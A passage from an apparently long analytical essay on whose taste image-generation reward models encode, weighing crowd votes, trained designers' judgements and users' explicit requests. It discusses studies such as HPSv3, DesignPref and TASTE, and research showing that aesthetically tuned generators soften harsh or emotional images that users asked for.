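Taylor and colleagues conclude from these measurements that the predictor reproduces three "gazes" from western art history: an imperial gaze that judges all art by white western tastes, a realist gaze, and a male gaze. They add that Schuhmann, one white western man, designed it to his own taste. These are interpretations, and some have stronger evidence than others.

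The realist one is well supported. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) reached a compatible result using a different method, lightening and darkening the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. Either change lowered the LAION score, and making the same change to the rest of the picture lowered it by about as much. The predictor seems mainly to penalise departures from the original photograph.

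The imperial reading fits the museum results less well. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works or the 6,887 works in the medieval department reached 6.5 either, although both groups belong to the core of the western canon. Taylor and colleagues allow that the scores may partly reflect a preference for flat pictures over objects. Comparing paintings and prints from different cultures would test this. The evidence for a male gaze comes from captions, which can show that a picture includes women but not how it presents them. Only about 2.5% of the captions in the top-scoring group mention women.

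The claim about one man's taste also needs qualifying. Most of the training images are scored by the average of some 200 strangers' votes, which doesn't preserve any one person's taste intact. Schuhmann's influence came from choosing which strangers to include and judging by eye when the result looked right. Those decisions matter a great deal, but he wasn't rating the pictures himself when he made them.

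### Raters who agree

Ma and colleagues took far more care over HPSv3. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair, and all had passed the test of agreement with professional artists. About 56% of the raters were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues present the raters' youth as an advantage because young people are familiar with current fashion. The paper gives no nationalities, and its limitations section contradicts its chart of ages by stating that nobody collected the raters' ages or professions. Readers therefore cannot check whether older people, or people from another country, would have voted differently.

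On average, 76.5% of raters chose the same answer, compared with 59.9% in the preceding dataset. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of better data, which probably explains some of the increase. But screening people for agreement can also be expected to raise it. Many pairs also set a good photograph or a recent model's image beside the output of a much weaker generator, which makes the choice easy.

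The filter that keeps only confident pairs can make a divided public look almost unanimous in the training data. In one example from Ma and colleagues, eight of nine raters agreed, which gave the pair a confidence of 0.98, above the 0.95 needed for training. Suppose eight of nine is the minimum that passes, and 60% of the public prefers the ornate poster to the plain one. A random group of nine would reach eight votes for either side only about 7% of the time, so the filter would usually drop the pair. When the pair did pass, the ornate poster would be the winner about 95% of the time.

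These raters are also only part of HPSv3's crowd, since the new collection supplied 652,000 of its roughly 1.5 million training pairs. Pick-a-Pic supplied 350,000, users of the image generator Midjourney 150,000, and ImageRewardDB 120,000. The last 250,000 were human judgements from the older dataset, selected by a model trained on hand-picked examples. The people in these groups answered different questions for different reasons, so it is hard to say whose combined preference the final score represents.

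Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, tested how well such a score fits particular people. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with around 15 raters per image. HPSv3's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the average ratings and 0.40 with individuals' own ratings. Part of that gap exists because an average contains less random noise than one person's ratings and is easier to predict. The researchers also trained a model that takes the individual rater into account. Its correlation with individuals' ratings was slightly higher, at 0.45.

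They then used each reward model to rewrite requests repeatedly, keeping the versions whose images scored highest, and asked people to choose between the results. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, images fitted to the viewer's own taste scored 1065, images fitted to somebody else's taste 1038, and images from the original requests 1016. Images optimised for HPSv3, the crowd's score, reached only 959. The test covered just 18 requests and six people's tastes. People preferred images fitted to a stranger's taste over the originals, so a good deal of taste must be shared, as the argument for the crowd requires. But the crowd's score failed to predict what people would like, since images optimised for it would lose to the originals about 58% of the time.

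### Votes for the face

Voters may also be responding to something other than the design. Mannering and colleagues' face-ranking experiment found strong evidence that people favour attractive faces, whether the wording was about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). But participants rated each face's attractiveness, from 0 to 100, after ranking it, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their rankings.

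Mannering and colleagues used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. In one simulation, they matched real photographs of less attractive faces against more attractive generated faces, with average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68. The generated faces finished about 124 leaderboard points ahead, which corresponds to winning two contests in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the two leads aren't directly comparable because the gap in attractiveness ratings was 34 in the first simulation and 10 in the second. The simulations show that a company could rise on a leaderboard by generating prettier people, but they don't measure how much this happens on existing leaderboards.

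Reward models trained on people's choices show the same tendency. In the researchers' test with edited faces, the correlation between attractiveness and score was highest for HPSv2.1, an earlier model in the HPS series. It was lowest, at 0.30, for ImageReward, and three other attributes correlated more strongly with that model's scores. ImageReward was trained on ImageRewardDB, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal liking. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for either of the two comparison models, the LAION predictor and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Several of the preference models started out as copies of CLIP, so the pattern probably came from the votes.

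Results from edited faces can mislead, though. Xu found that the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin on AI-generated faces but favoured lighter skin, much less strongly, on real photographs. Mannering and colleagues partly guarded against this by also testing HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both, which is a clear link but accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in scores.

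Even a moderate link can have large effects once a generator optimises for it. When Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 generated portraits for HPSv2.1, a classifier recorded 61 changes from male to female and 3 from female to male. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to several reward models. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. When the starting images showed Black people and the requests did not mention race, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the results as white after optimisation for ImageReward or HPS. These findings are compatible with Xu's, because a change in skin lightness is much smaller than a change in apparent race.

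It would be unfair to blame the voters for all of this. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that bias can also enter through the images people had to choose from, the prompts behind them and the design of the reward model. People on Pick-a-Pic chose between pairs of pictures, and something like a rule that women should wear less emerged when the model was fitted to those choices, although nobody had voted for such a rule.

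A defender can accept the finding about attractiveness and deny that it is a fault, because people enjoy looking at attractive faces and a score that measures what people enjoy ought to reflect that. The argument is consistent, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that votes show which image is better made, and companies cite leaderboards as evidence for that claim. The argument also does little to help a theatre whose leading actor is a craggy man of sixty, because its designer needs to know which poster makes the best use of his face.

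### What a better sample would change

Defenders of the crowd can reply that most of these findings reflect bad samples (50 enthusiasts, 18 volunteers and a pool of mostly young adults) and are no argument against asking people. A maker could recruit raters from many countries and age groups, give each the same weight, and keep the pairs they disagree about.

Researchers have begun to sample raters more carefully. *CulturalFrames* recruited raters separately in ten countries, from 25 people in Japan to 83 in South Africa, to test whether images met cultural expectations. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) balanced its raters by gender, ethnicity and age, but asked them to judge harm, not taste. Better sampling of this kind would stop a few dozen keen volunteers from dominating a dataset and show whether older people share young raters' preferences.

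It would also require decisions that can't be drawn from any sample. Every rater for *Whose View of Safety?* lived in the United States or Britain and spoke fluent English, and the researchers filled the East Asian group from the recruitment platform's "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" categories. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), the Chilean group was 78% male and the Chinese group 68% female, so comparing those countries partly means comparing men with women. A maker can correct such imbalances only after deciding which differences between people matter for taste. The maker must also consider where the design will be used, because even a perfect sample of the world's population would be the wrong one for a poster in a single town.

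Even if the raters of the three posters represented the public exactly, the mean and the pairwise votes would still pick different winners. In *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, Goree objects to treating the average rating as the correct answer at all, and calls the usual practice of grading models against it backwards. He and his colleagues instead built a camera app with no shutter button, which takes a picture whenever an aesthetic model gives the scene a high score. People found the app annoying, but they learned what each model rewarded and could say whether that made sense to them. A larger sample would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't give anyone that understanding.

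Adding more raters would not remove a bias that most of them share. A larger sample reduces random error, so if people everywhere rank attractive faces higher, a million votes will measure that tendency more precisely than a thousand. Changing the wording of the question may help more, since Mannering and colleagues found a weaker effect when they asked about quality.

The objection about unequal stakes also remains. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, the design company Canva and two American universities, responds to it by replacing the single crowd with a separate scoring model for each community that appears in the images. The researchers built three, with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments and with organisations for people of short stature in Kenya and the United States. A general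 crowd has no particular reason to vote for pictures of blind students at school or blind people at work, but the Kenyan blind community wanted them because many people in Kenya think that educating blind children is pointless.

Each community chose 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to appear. A lead designated by the community then rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers did not use pairwise votes because the leads had found it hard to choose between two images that failed in different ways. The resulting models matched the communities' ratings significantly better than standard scores did, although one model was unreliable because its community supplied too few ratings.

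This arrangement gives the people in the pictures more say than the people looking at them. It also relies on one rater, whereas Ma and colleagues used at least nine. The lead has authority because they consulted the members and built a consensus beforehand, but a member who still disagrees has no separate vote in the score.

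## Trained designers: how far the experts agree

Ma and colleagues let professional artists decide which members of the public could rate images for HPSv3. A maker could go further and tune a generator on trained designers' judgements alone. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. Training and practice improve a person's judgement of designs.
2. As people's judgements improve, they converge.
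3. The verdict on which good judges converge is the standard for a good design.
4. So a maker should tune the generator towards trained designers' verdicts.

This is close to Hume's account of true judges, except that a portfolio and years of paid work replace his five qualities. It also matches how clients behave. The theatre hires a designer partly because it expects her to notice things its director would miss.

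There is some evidence that training improves judgement, though much of it concerns art. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes an experiment in which people rated the complexity of artworks twice, and experts were far more consistent than laypeople. In another experiment, sponsorship made laypeople judge paintings more favourably but had less effect on experts. Judgement that is more consistent and less swayed by sponsorship is plausibly better. Training also changes what people like. According to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, expertise affected how beautiful people found artworks, although basic emotional responses were similar across groups. This change in taste need not be an improvement, and Bourdieu would expect the same result from schooling that only taught people what to admire.

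The studies of working designers mostly test whether their judgements converge.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce four mobile app screens for each of 100 descriptions. Pairing the four screens in every possible way gave 600 pairs. Twenty designers each judged every pair, saying which screen was better and whether it was slightly or much better. They could not declare a tie.

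On average, two designers picked the same winner 62.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.25. When the strength of preference also had to match, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.10. Part of that drop comes from designers using the scale differently. One answered "much better" for almost 94% of pairs, and another almost never did.

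Designers agreed most on forms, at 72%, followed by lists, phone dialers and search pages at 66% to 68%. They agreed only 54% to 57% of the time on login, camera, media player and terms-of-service screens. Peng and colleagues suggest that the better design is easier to identify when the layout is structured and has one clear main action. But a login screen is also simple and has an obvious main button. Perhaps current models seldom get login screens wrong, so designers have only the style to disagree about.

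To find out why designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues took 106 pairs that had split the group 10–10 or 11–9. Thirteen of the designers wrote reasons for their choices, and GPT-5 sorted the reasons into themes. Four disputes kept coming up:

- whether a screen should show a short list of options or a fuller one
- whether light, neutral colours look trustworthy or dark, saturated ones look premium
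- whether large photographs add warmth or distract from the task
- whether one button should dominate or the screen should offer more functions

On camera screens, for example, some designers wanted a single clear capture button, while others found such a sparse screen underpowered. Everyone could see how many buttons there were, so neither side seems to have missed anything. But their explanations are weaker evidence than they look. The designers wrote them afterwards, with their earlier choices in front of them, so even someone who had chosen almost at random could have come up with a reason.

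This was arguably a poor test of expertise. The designers needed only one year of professional experience, and some were recruited through a university mailing list. They were also instructed to choose according to their "personal preferences" and, if both screens were flawed, to pick the one they would rather start fixing. A designer who follows those instructions is reporting her own taste or which screen she would rather work on, and she might choose differently if a client asked which one to publish.

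Peng and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn one designer's taste. They started from UIClip, a model that scores screenshots of interfaces, and tuned a separate copy on 360 choices by each designer. On 120 other pairs, these copies predicted the designer's choice 60.2% of the time on average. They were more accurate than a single model trained on all the designers' 7,200 choices (57.5%) and one trained on a random 360 of those choices (56.7%).

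The shared model predicted the exact answer out of four more often than the individual models did, 41.2% of the time against 34.4%. But three quarters of all answers were "slightly better", so a model that picked winners as well as the shared one and always answered "slightly better" would score higher, at about 43%. The individual models' predictions rose and fell with the designers' answers slightly more closely than the shared model's did.

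All these models were weak predictors. GPT-5 picked the winner in 57.7% of pairs without seeing any designer's choices. The 20 designers also judged the same 120 test pairs, so a few unusual screens could account for much of the 2.7-percentage-point gap.

### Nine criteria and a written brief

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test a defender would want. The study was a joint project of Lica World, a San Francisco company that has also released a large dataset of design layouts, and Contra, a network for freelance creative professionals. The ten designers who took part had 4 to 10 years of experience and earned about $90 an hour. They saw the brief before the designs and were asked to judge whether each design would work as something a brand would publish.

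The designers formed two panels of five. One panel saw briefs that described the intended style, and the other saw briefs that described the layout and contents. For each of nine criteria, a panel judged designs for 80 briefs. Each brief had four designs, one from each of four image generators. Each designer compared the four designs two at a time, which produced a ranking.

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones average 0. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order. The final three rows are comparisons the researchers drew from older datasets, using groups of the same size.

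| What people judged | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Requested text is present and correct | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout matches the description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference, layout briefs | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference, style briefs | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colours match the description | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
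| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| *Sushi* | 0.144 | 57% |
| *Films* | 0.216 | 61% |
| *AI-generated images, rated for HPSv2* | 0.302 | 65% |

Experienced designers who were given a brief therefore agreed about as much as people agree about sushi and films. They agreed slightly less than the designers in DesignPref, although the two groups judged different designs. The agreement is slight but real, because random rankings would almost never produce figures this far above zero over so many briefs.

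The designers in the study by Zhu and colleagues agreed most on the criteria that require the least design expertise. The study reports that typography and spatial accuracy carry roughly twice the signal of colour harmony, but two of its criteria are called typography. The one with the strong signal covers whether the words in the brief appear and are spelled correctly, which a proofreader could check. The other, typographic craft, covers the choice of typeface, spacing and alignment, and it scored little higher than colour harmony.

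Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, another study from Contra. Twenty-eight professionals from 13 countries judged AI-generated advertisements, brand images, videos, web pages and desktop apps. They consistently agreed more about whether a design followed the request than about its visual appeal. Their agreement on rankings also changed with the stage of the work, as measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for final corrections, as reviewers turned to lettering and contrast. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the final stage every model was producing a usable page, and the reviewers increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

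None of this shows that training has failed to make designers agree more. The HPSv2 raters agreed more than the designers did, but they judged different images and answered a different question. A proper test would have untrained people judge the same designs under the same instructions. If they agreed only 52% of the time, the designers' 58% would suggest that training does increase agreement.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how well nine existing models predicted which of two designs the majority of a panel had preferred. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.499 (the LAION predictor) to 0.543 (HPSv2.1). The LAION predictor takes only the image as input, not the brief, and it scored 0.411 on correct text. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 0.611.

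The researchers compare that figure with a ceiling of 0.741, the rate at which a single designer sides with the panel's majority. But that designer's own vote helps to make the majority. Five people tossing coins would each side with the majority 69% of the time, so 0.741 is much less impressive than it looks. The published vote splits allow a fairer calculation:

- All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs. Any one of them matches the majority of the other four.
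- The vote was 4–1 on 36.1% of pairs. Four of the five match the majority of the others, a rate of 0.8.
- The vote was 3–2 on 46.6% of pairs. A designer on the winning side leaves the others tied 2–2, which counts as half a match, and a designer on the losing side doesn't match. The rate is 0.3.

Together these give 0.173 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3, or about 0.60. By this measure the small model predicts the panel roughly as well as another designer would. But it was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed, so it still misses much of what they agree on.

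### Noise, private taste or rival schools

The 62% agreement in DesignPref could come from any of three very different professions:

- Everyone shares one taste but applies it unreliably, choosing the better screen only three times in four. Two designers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5% of the time.
- Everyone agrees about a quarter of the pairs. On the rest, each designer has a settled taste unrelated to anyone else's, so two designers agree half the time. That is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.
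- Three quarters of designers belong to one school and the rest to another, and the two schools disagree about every pair. The figure is again 0.75² + 0.25².

How a maker should respond depends on why the experts disagree. If the disagreement is noise, averaging many votes will recover their shared taste. If it comes from private taste, the votes on most pairs will nearly cancel out. If the experts belong to rival schools, the average will be the larger school's taste, labelled as expert opinion.

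In their pure forms, these explanations predict different numbers of close votes. Among 600 pairs judged by 20 designers, unreliable shared taste would produce about 24 splits of 10–10 or 11–9, private taste would produce about 220, and two schools of taste would produce none. If the 106 close pairs that Peng and colleagues examined were the only ones, the votes reflect a mixture of these explanations.

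The most direct way to identify noise is to have people rate the same things twice, as in a method by the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp that *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* discusses. Changes in a person's own ratings are noise, while a difference from other people that appears both times is private taste. The method is less good at comparing groups. *Warm, lively, rough?* applied it to art history students and laypeople, but could describe differences between the groups without testing them, because there was no sound way to calculate margins of error.

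Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report asking designers to repeat their choices, so there is only indirect evidence of how much of their disagreement is noise. Some of it comes from DesignPref's models of individual designers. If disagreement were all noise, a model fitted to one designer's past choices would predict her future ones no better than a model trained on everybody's. Peng and colleagues found that the individual models did slightly better, which suggests that designers have some settled personal taste.

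In TASTE, Zhu and colleagues found no contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 3,600 rankings of four designs. A designer who chose at random in each of the six comparisons would contradict herself 62.5% of the time. Taken at face value, the result means that each designer had a definite order in mind, though the orders differed between designers. But people are rarely that consistent, and the designers kept comparing until their ranking was settled, so the procedure may have removed contradictions.

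Zhu and colleagues themselves favour noise as the explanation. They looked for cycles of the same kind in the choices of each panel's majority. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21% of briefs, and the panels produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking with individual noise, that the results rule out rival factions, and that one model should serve all the designers.

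The conclusion about factions doesn't follow. Suppose three members of a five-person panel always rank designs by one school's taste, and the other two by another's. The three win every vote, so the majority's ranking is the same as theirs, which has no cycle. Cycles need at least three groups whose rankings conflict in a particular way. The test can therefore rule out some kinds of rivalry but not the simplest kind, in which a majority school outvotes a minority one.

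Hopkins and colleagues read the disagreement in their own study the opposite way, although Contra took part in both projects. They think professionals who differ about visual appeal are showing legitimate taste, and that a model should stay adjustable on appeal instead of learning one answer. One of their examples is an advertising image that one reviewer called "editorial and stylish" and another thought looked cheap. A single round of ratings can't show whether professionals agree less on appeal because their tastes differ, as this example suggests, or because appeal is harder to judge reliably.

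In each TASTE panel, one designer disagreed with the others on most criteria. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such a designer less weight in training or collecting a second round of answers. Reducing the weight makes sense if the designer was careless, but if she has a consistent taste that her colleagues lack, it discounts the only evidence of that taste in the data.

Peng and colleagues say that a larger sample might reveal groups of designers, such as minimalists. Looking for such schools would take many more designers judging the same pairs. Researchers could start with the disputes the study found, and check whether designers who like dark screens also tend to like dense layouts and large photographs. Those preferences belong to a school if they occur together, but are only individual if each varies independently.

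Even when designers disagree consistently, one side may be wrong. Whether a sparse camera screen is better than a full one depends partly on how well people take photographs with each, and a trial could count the shots they miss. If they miss fewer with the sparse screen, the designers who chose it were better judges of its usefulness. But if they do equally well with both, neither side need be wrong.

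A defender of the experts has a good reply to all this, which is that the argument doesn't need any two designers to agree. Hume asked for a joint verdict, and the joint verdict of a large panel can be stable even when its members often differ. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how closely the average of n raters would match the average of another n raters of the same kind:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

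Here r is the agreement between individuals, for which alpha is a reasonable stand-in. With 20 designers and an alpha of 0.25, reliability is about 0.87, so a second panel of 20 would give much the same average. With five designers and an alpha of about 0.19, as in TASTE, reliability is only 0.54. Low agreement is therefore a reason to hire more designers, and it doesn't prove that there is nothing to learn from them.

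The reply defends the verdict's stability but weakens the case for treating it as a standard. A large crowd's average is stable too, and that did not show why the people it outvoted should accept it. If nine of 20 designers prefer the dark screen, a second panel may well split the same way, but those nine have still seen everything the other eleven saw. Only the claim that training makes each vote better sets the designers' average apart from the crowd's, and nobody has tested that claim on these designs for questions such as colour and tone.

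### Corrections instead of votes

Designers seldom spend their day choosing between two finished screens. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, a study from Apple, asked whether a model would learn more from the things they normally do. The researchers recruited 21 designers inside the company, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. Each spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks:

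- choosing the better of two generated screens
- writing comments on one screen
- drawing boxes or points on a screen and attaching a note to each
- editing the screen directly in design software

Wu and colleagues turned each comment, drawing and direct edit into a pair of screens for training. For a direct edit, the pair was the original screen and the designer's version. For comments and drawings, a language model rewrote the screen's code to follow the designer's feedback, and the researchers labelled the new version as better.

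Votes were by far the quickest to collect. The designers produced 1,063 votes, 181 annotated drawings, 152 sets of comments and 64 direct edits. Six members of the research team then judged samples of the pairs without knowing which screen the designer had favoured or which task the pair came from. They chose the designer's preferred screen in 76.1% of pairs from direct edits, 63.6% from drawings, 57.3% from comments and 49.2% from votes, the last being no better than chance.

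These percentages don't all measure the same thing. A vote is a choice between two rival screens, and the researchers had already used an automatic score to remove the obviously bad ones. Judging an edit means comparing a screen with an improved version of itself, which is usually easier. The 76% shows that other people can see the improvement a designer makes, but it is little evidence about whether two designers would make the same one.

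Wu and colleagues next trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to tune Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly downloadable model that writes code. The same six researchers compared the results without knowing which model had made which screen. Tuning on drawings or direct edits improved the model. Drawings did slightly better than edits, perhaps because there were nearly three times as many, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning on votes or comments made no significant difference. The reward model trained on the 181 drawings also improved two other Qwen code-writing models. The judges preferred screens from the better of these to those from GPT-5, which is thought to be far larger.

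The votes may have failed because they were too noisy for the model to learn anything from them, or because the model learned the designers' taste and the judges did not share it. The judges had agreed with only 49.2% of the designers' votes, so even a generator that followed those votes perfectly could not be expected to please them. Using a panel of outside designers as judges would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

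There are still good reasons to expect more from a correction than from a vote. Two checkout pages may differ in many ways, and a vote doesn't show which of them mattered. If a designer enlarges the total price on one page, the before and after versions differ only in the size of the price, so the reward model can connect the higher score to that change. She can also produce a page the generator would never have offered, whereas a vote between two poor pages can only reward one of them.

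Corrections also turn some disagreements into useful data. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout page on which the total is hard to find. One designer might highlight it with colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. If they had voted between those two solutions, their votes would have cancelled out, but as corrections, both teach the model that the original page had a fault and that it can be fixed in more than one way.

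This works because the two designers agree about the fault, but they would disagree about many of the contested pairs in DesignPref. One designer might darken a pale login screen to make it look premium, while another might lighten a dark one to make it look trustworthy. Each correction marks the new version as better, so a single reward model trained on both gets contradictory examples about the same colours. The maker then has to decide whose corrections to keep.

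## The person giving the brief: when a model overrides the request

A panel's disagreements need not trouble a designer who knows what she wants. If she asks for a dark login screen, it hardly matters that nine of her colleagues would have picked a light one. Perhaps a generator should simply serve the person whose request it receives. The case takes five steps:

1. A generator is an instrument for making designs.
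2. An instrument should carry out its user's intention.
3. An explicit request is the best evidence of that intention.
4. A general preference is at most a guess about what a user would like.
5. So where the two conflict, the request outranks the preference.

The user is whoever writes the request. For the theatre's poster, that is the designer, acting on the theatre's brief.

This argument doesn't require the user to have good taste or anyone else to share it, so it avoids the problems of relying on either the crowd or experts. Its second step needs limits, because some requests would harm other people. Its third step can also fail, since a café owner who asks for a "vintage" menu may be picturing cream paper and an old typeface, without the stains. A human designer would notice the ambiguity and ask. But the more exactly a request describes the result, the harder it is to argue that the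 user meant something else.

### Defaults and overrides

No request specifies everything. "A poster for a winter play" leaves open the colours, the light, the typeface and whether anyone appears in the picture, so the generator has to fill these in. The Decoder reports in *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* that, by the company's own account, Midjourney's algorithms had filled such gaps with "preferences" that mostly reflected the combined tastes and biases of Midjourney's users.

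Unlike a default of this kind, an override contradicts something the user specified. For example, the designer asks for a blurred, underexposed photograph in which the actor's face is hard to make out, and the generator returns a sharp portrait in golden light. She can usually tell a default from an override by adding words to her request. If a picture comes back with a blue sky, she can ask for a grey one. The blue was a default if the sky turns grey, but the tool is overriding her if it stays blue however she asks.

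When a user leaves something unspecified, a model can reasonably default to what most people like, since she will probably be content with it. That reasoning doesn't justify overriding what she did specify. But it can be hard to tell whether a model has overridden a request, because words like "gloomy" come in degrees, and a generator can produce the mildest gloom the word allows. Researchers therefore need to measure how often tuned generators override their users.

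### Three hundred requests for ugly pictures

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that following instructions should take priority over general taste. An earlier version, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. The researchers chose 300 captions at random from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they sampled two to four visual qualities, such as clarity, lighting, colour or emotion, and looked up the description of a bad example of each in the rating guidelines for another dataset, VisionReward. A language model then combined the caption and those descriptions into a new request. For instance, a caption about a pizza became a request for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of one.

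Ten generators each made one image from the plain caption and one from the harsh request. Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles text and images, then picked the image that better fitted the harsh request. A generator succeeded if Qwen3-VL picked the image made from that request, and failed if it picked the other or called a tie. The last column below gives the average HPSv3 score of the images made from the harsh request, measured against the plain caption. A high score means the images still looked conventionally attractive.

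| Generator | Tuning | Success rate | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some aesthetic tuning already | 56.0% | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev, tuned towards HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36.3% | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Flux Dev, tuned to follow complex requests | 59.7% | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | An untuned Flux, tuned to one company's taste | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| SDXL | Base model | 71.7% | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | SDXL family, strong aesthetic tuning | 58.0% | 7.1 |
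| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 70.7% | 6.5 |
| The same | Tuned to follow requests | 72.3% | 6.6 |
| The same | Tuned towards PickScore | 68.7% | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 99.0% | 2.7 |

DanceFlux failed almost two thirds of the time. It was tuned from Flux Dev, and comparing the two gives the clearest evidence that aesthetic tuning can make a generator less likely to follow requests. The difference is far too large to be chance. Tuning towards PickScore lowered the success rate by only two points, which could easily be chance. But the success rate counts any improvement as a success, however small. The PickScore version's images scored about four points higher than the base model's, so it seems to have moved in the direction users asked for but stopped well short.

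Flux Krea's good result is harder to interpret because the model started from a version of Flux without the earlier tuning. The comparison with DanceFlux therefore can't separate the effect of Krea's chosen taste from that of a better starting point. Nano Banana's 99% shows that a generator can make attractive pictures by default and still produce ugly ones on request.

To check the judge, Guo and colleagues had 18 people label 40 image pairs between them. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 85% of the time when scored as in the table. But the researchers had removed images that might upset people, so the check is only weak evidence of how well the judge handles the bleakest requests.

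They then gave the reward models the same pairs, excluding ties, along with the harsh request. HPSv3, whose raters had passed a test of agreement with artists, scored the better-fitting image higher in only 38% of pairs. The figure was 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore. It was 91% for CLIP and 97% for BLIP, which match images to text and were not trained on preferences. Since some of the reward models started from CLIP or BLIP, Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training caused the failures, not the complexity of the requests.

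The test is somewhat lopsided because, judging by the published scores, the harsh image was the right answer in roughly nine or more of every ten pairs. A model that always chose the uglier picture would have done about as well as CLIP, so a high score doesn't prove that a model judged the images against the prompt. HPSv3's low score is still informative, because random guessing would have got half the pairs right.

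PickScore's better result may be partly due to its raters judging images they had requested themselves. Someone who asked for a blurry pizza is less likely than a stranger to mark it down for blur. The reward models differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a suggestion, but it points to a possible defence of votes. If most people who type "grainy" prefer a light grain to a heavy one, their choices are evidence of what they meant by the word.

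### Angry faces and *The Scream*

A poster for a tragedy may depend on an actor's grief or rage. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited each one to look sad, angry or frightened, trying to keep the rest of the image unchanged. When the request described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version above the happy one only 19% of the time. The figures were 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP scored the requested emotion higher 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness. On their conference poster, one face scores 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid.

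The generators showed a similar bias. When a request described a neutral scene and mentioned a negative emotion only once, DanceFlux usually produced a neutral or even cheerful face, though it could produce happy faces when asked. This kind of override is easier to recognise than one involving muddy colours or awkward composition, because most people can see whether a face is angry.

A generator might fail at harsh images only because it can't start one from scratch. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving Flux Krea and DanceFlux harsh images made by Nano Banana, along with the harsh requests, and having them edit the images at half strength. Both made the images prettier, raising HPSv3 scores by 2.2 points for Flux Krea and 3.1 for DanceFlux. Even with a harsh image to work from, both models softened the harshness the user had asked to keep.

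The researchers also scored famous paintings, each with a factual caption that a language model had written. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, although the Matisse caption named the style. Polished AI images usually score about 10 to 15. Roughly 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of rated artworks, also scored low, and some reward models placed them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

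Guo and colleagues anticipate the objection that these reward models learned mainly from AI images, so their scores for a painting may reflect how much it differs from those images rather than taste. They reply that current generators can imitate such styles, that failing to recognise important art is itself a bias, and that tuning on these scores will make generators less likely to produce similar work, whatever the cause of the scores.

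The last reply is too strong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences between scores are meaningful, and a reward model learns these differences from images made for the same request. Neither the formula nor the training determines how scores should compare between a caption about a figure on a bridge and one about a pizza. Reinforcement learning also compares images within a single request, so it would discourage a generator from making an image like *The Scream* only if a prettier answer to the same request scored higher. The 300 harsh requests test this directly, which makes them much better evidence than the scores for paintings, such as the 5.23 for Munch.

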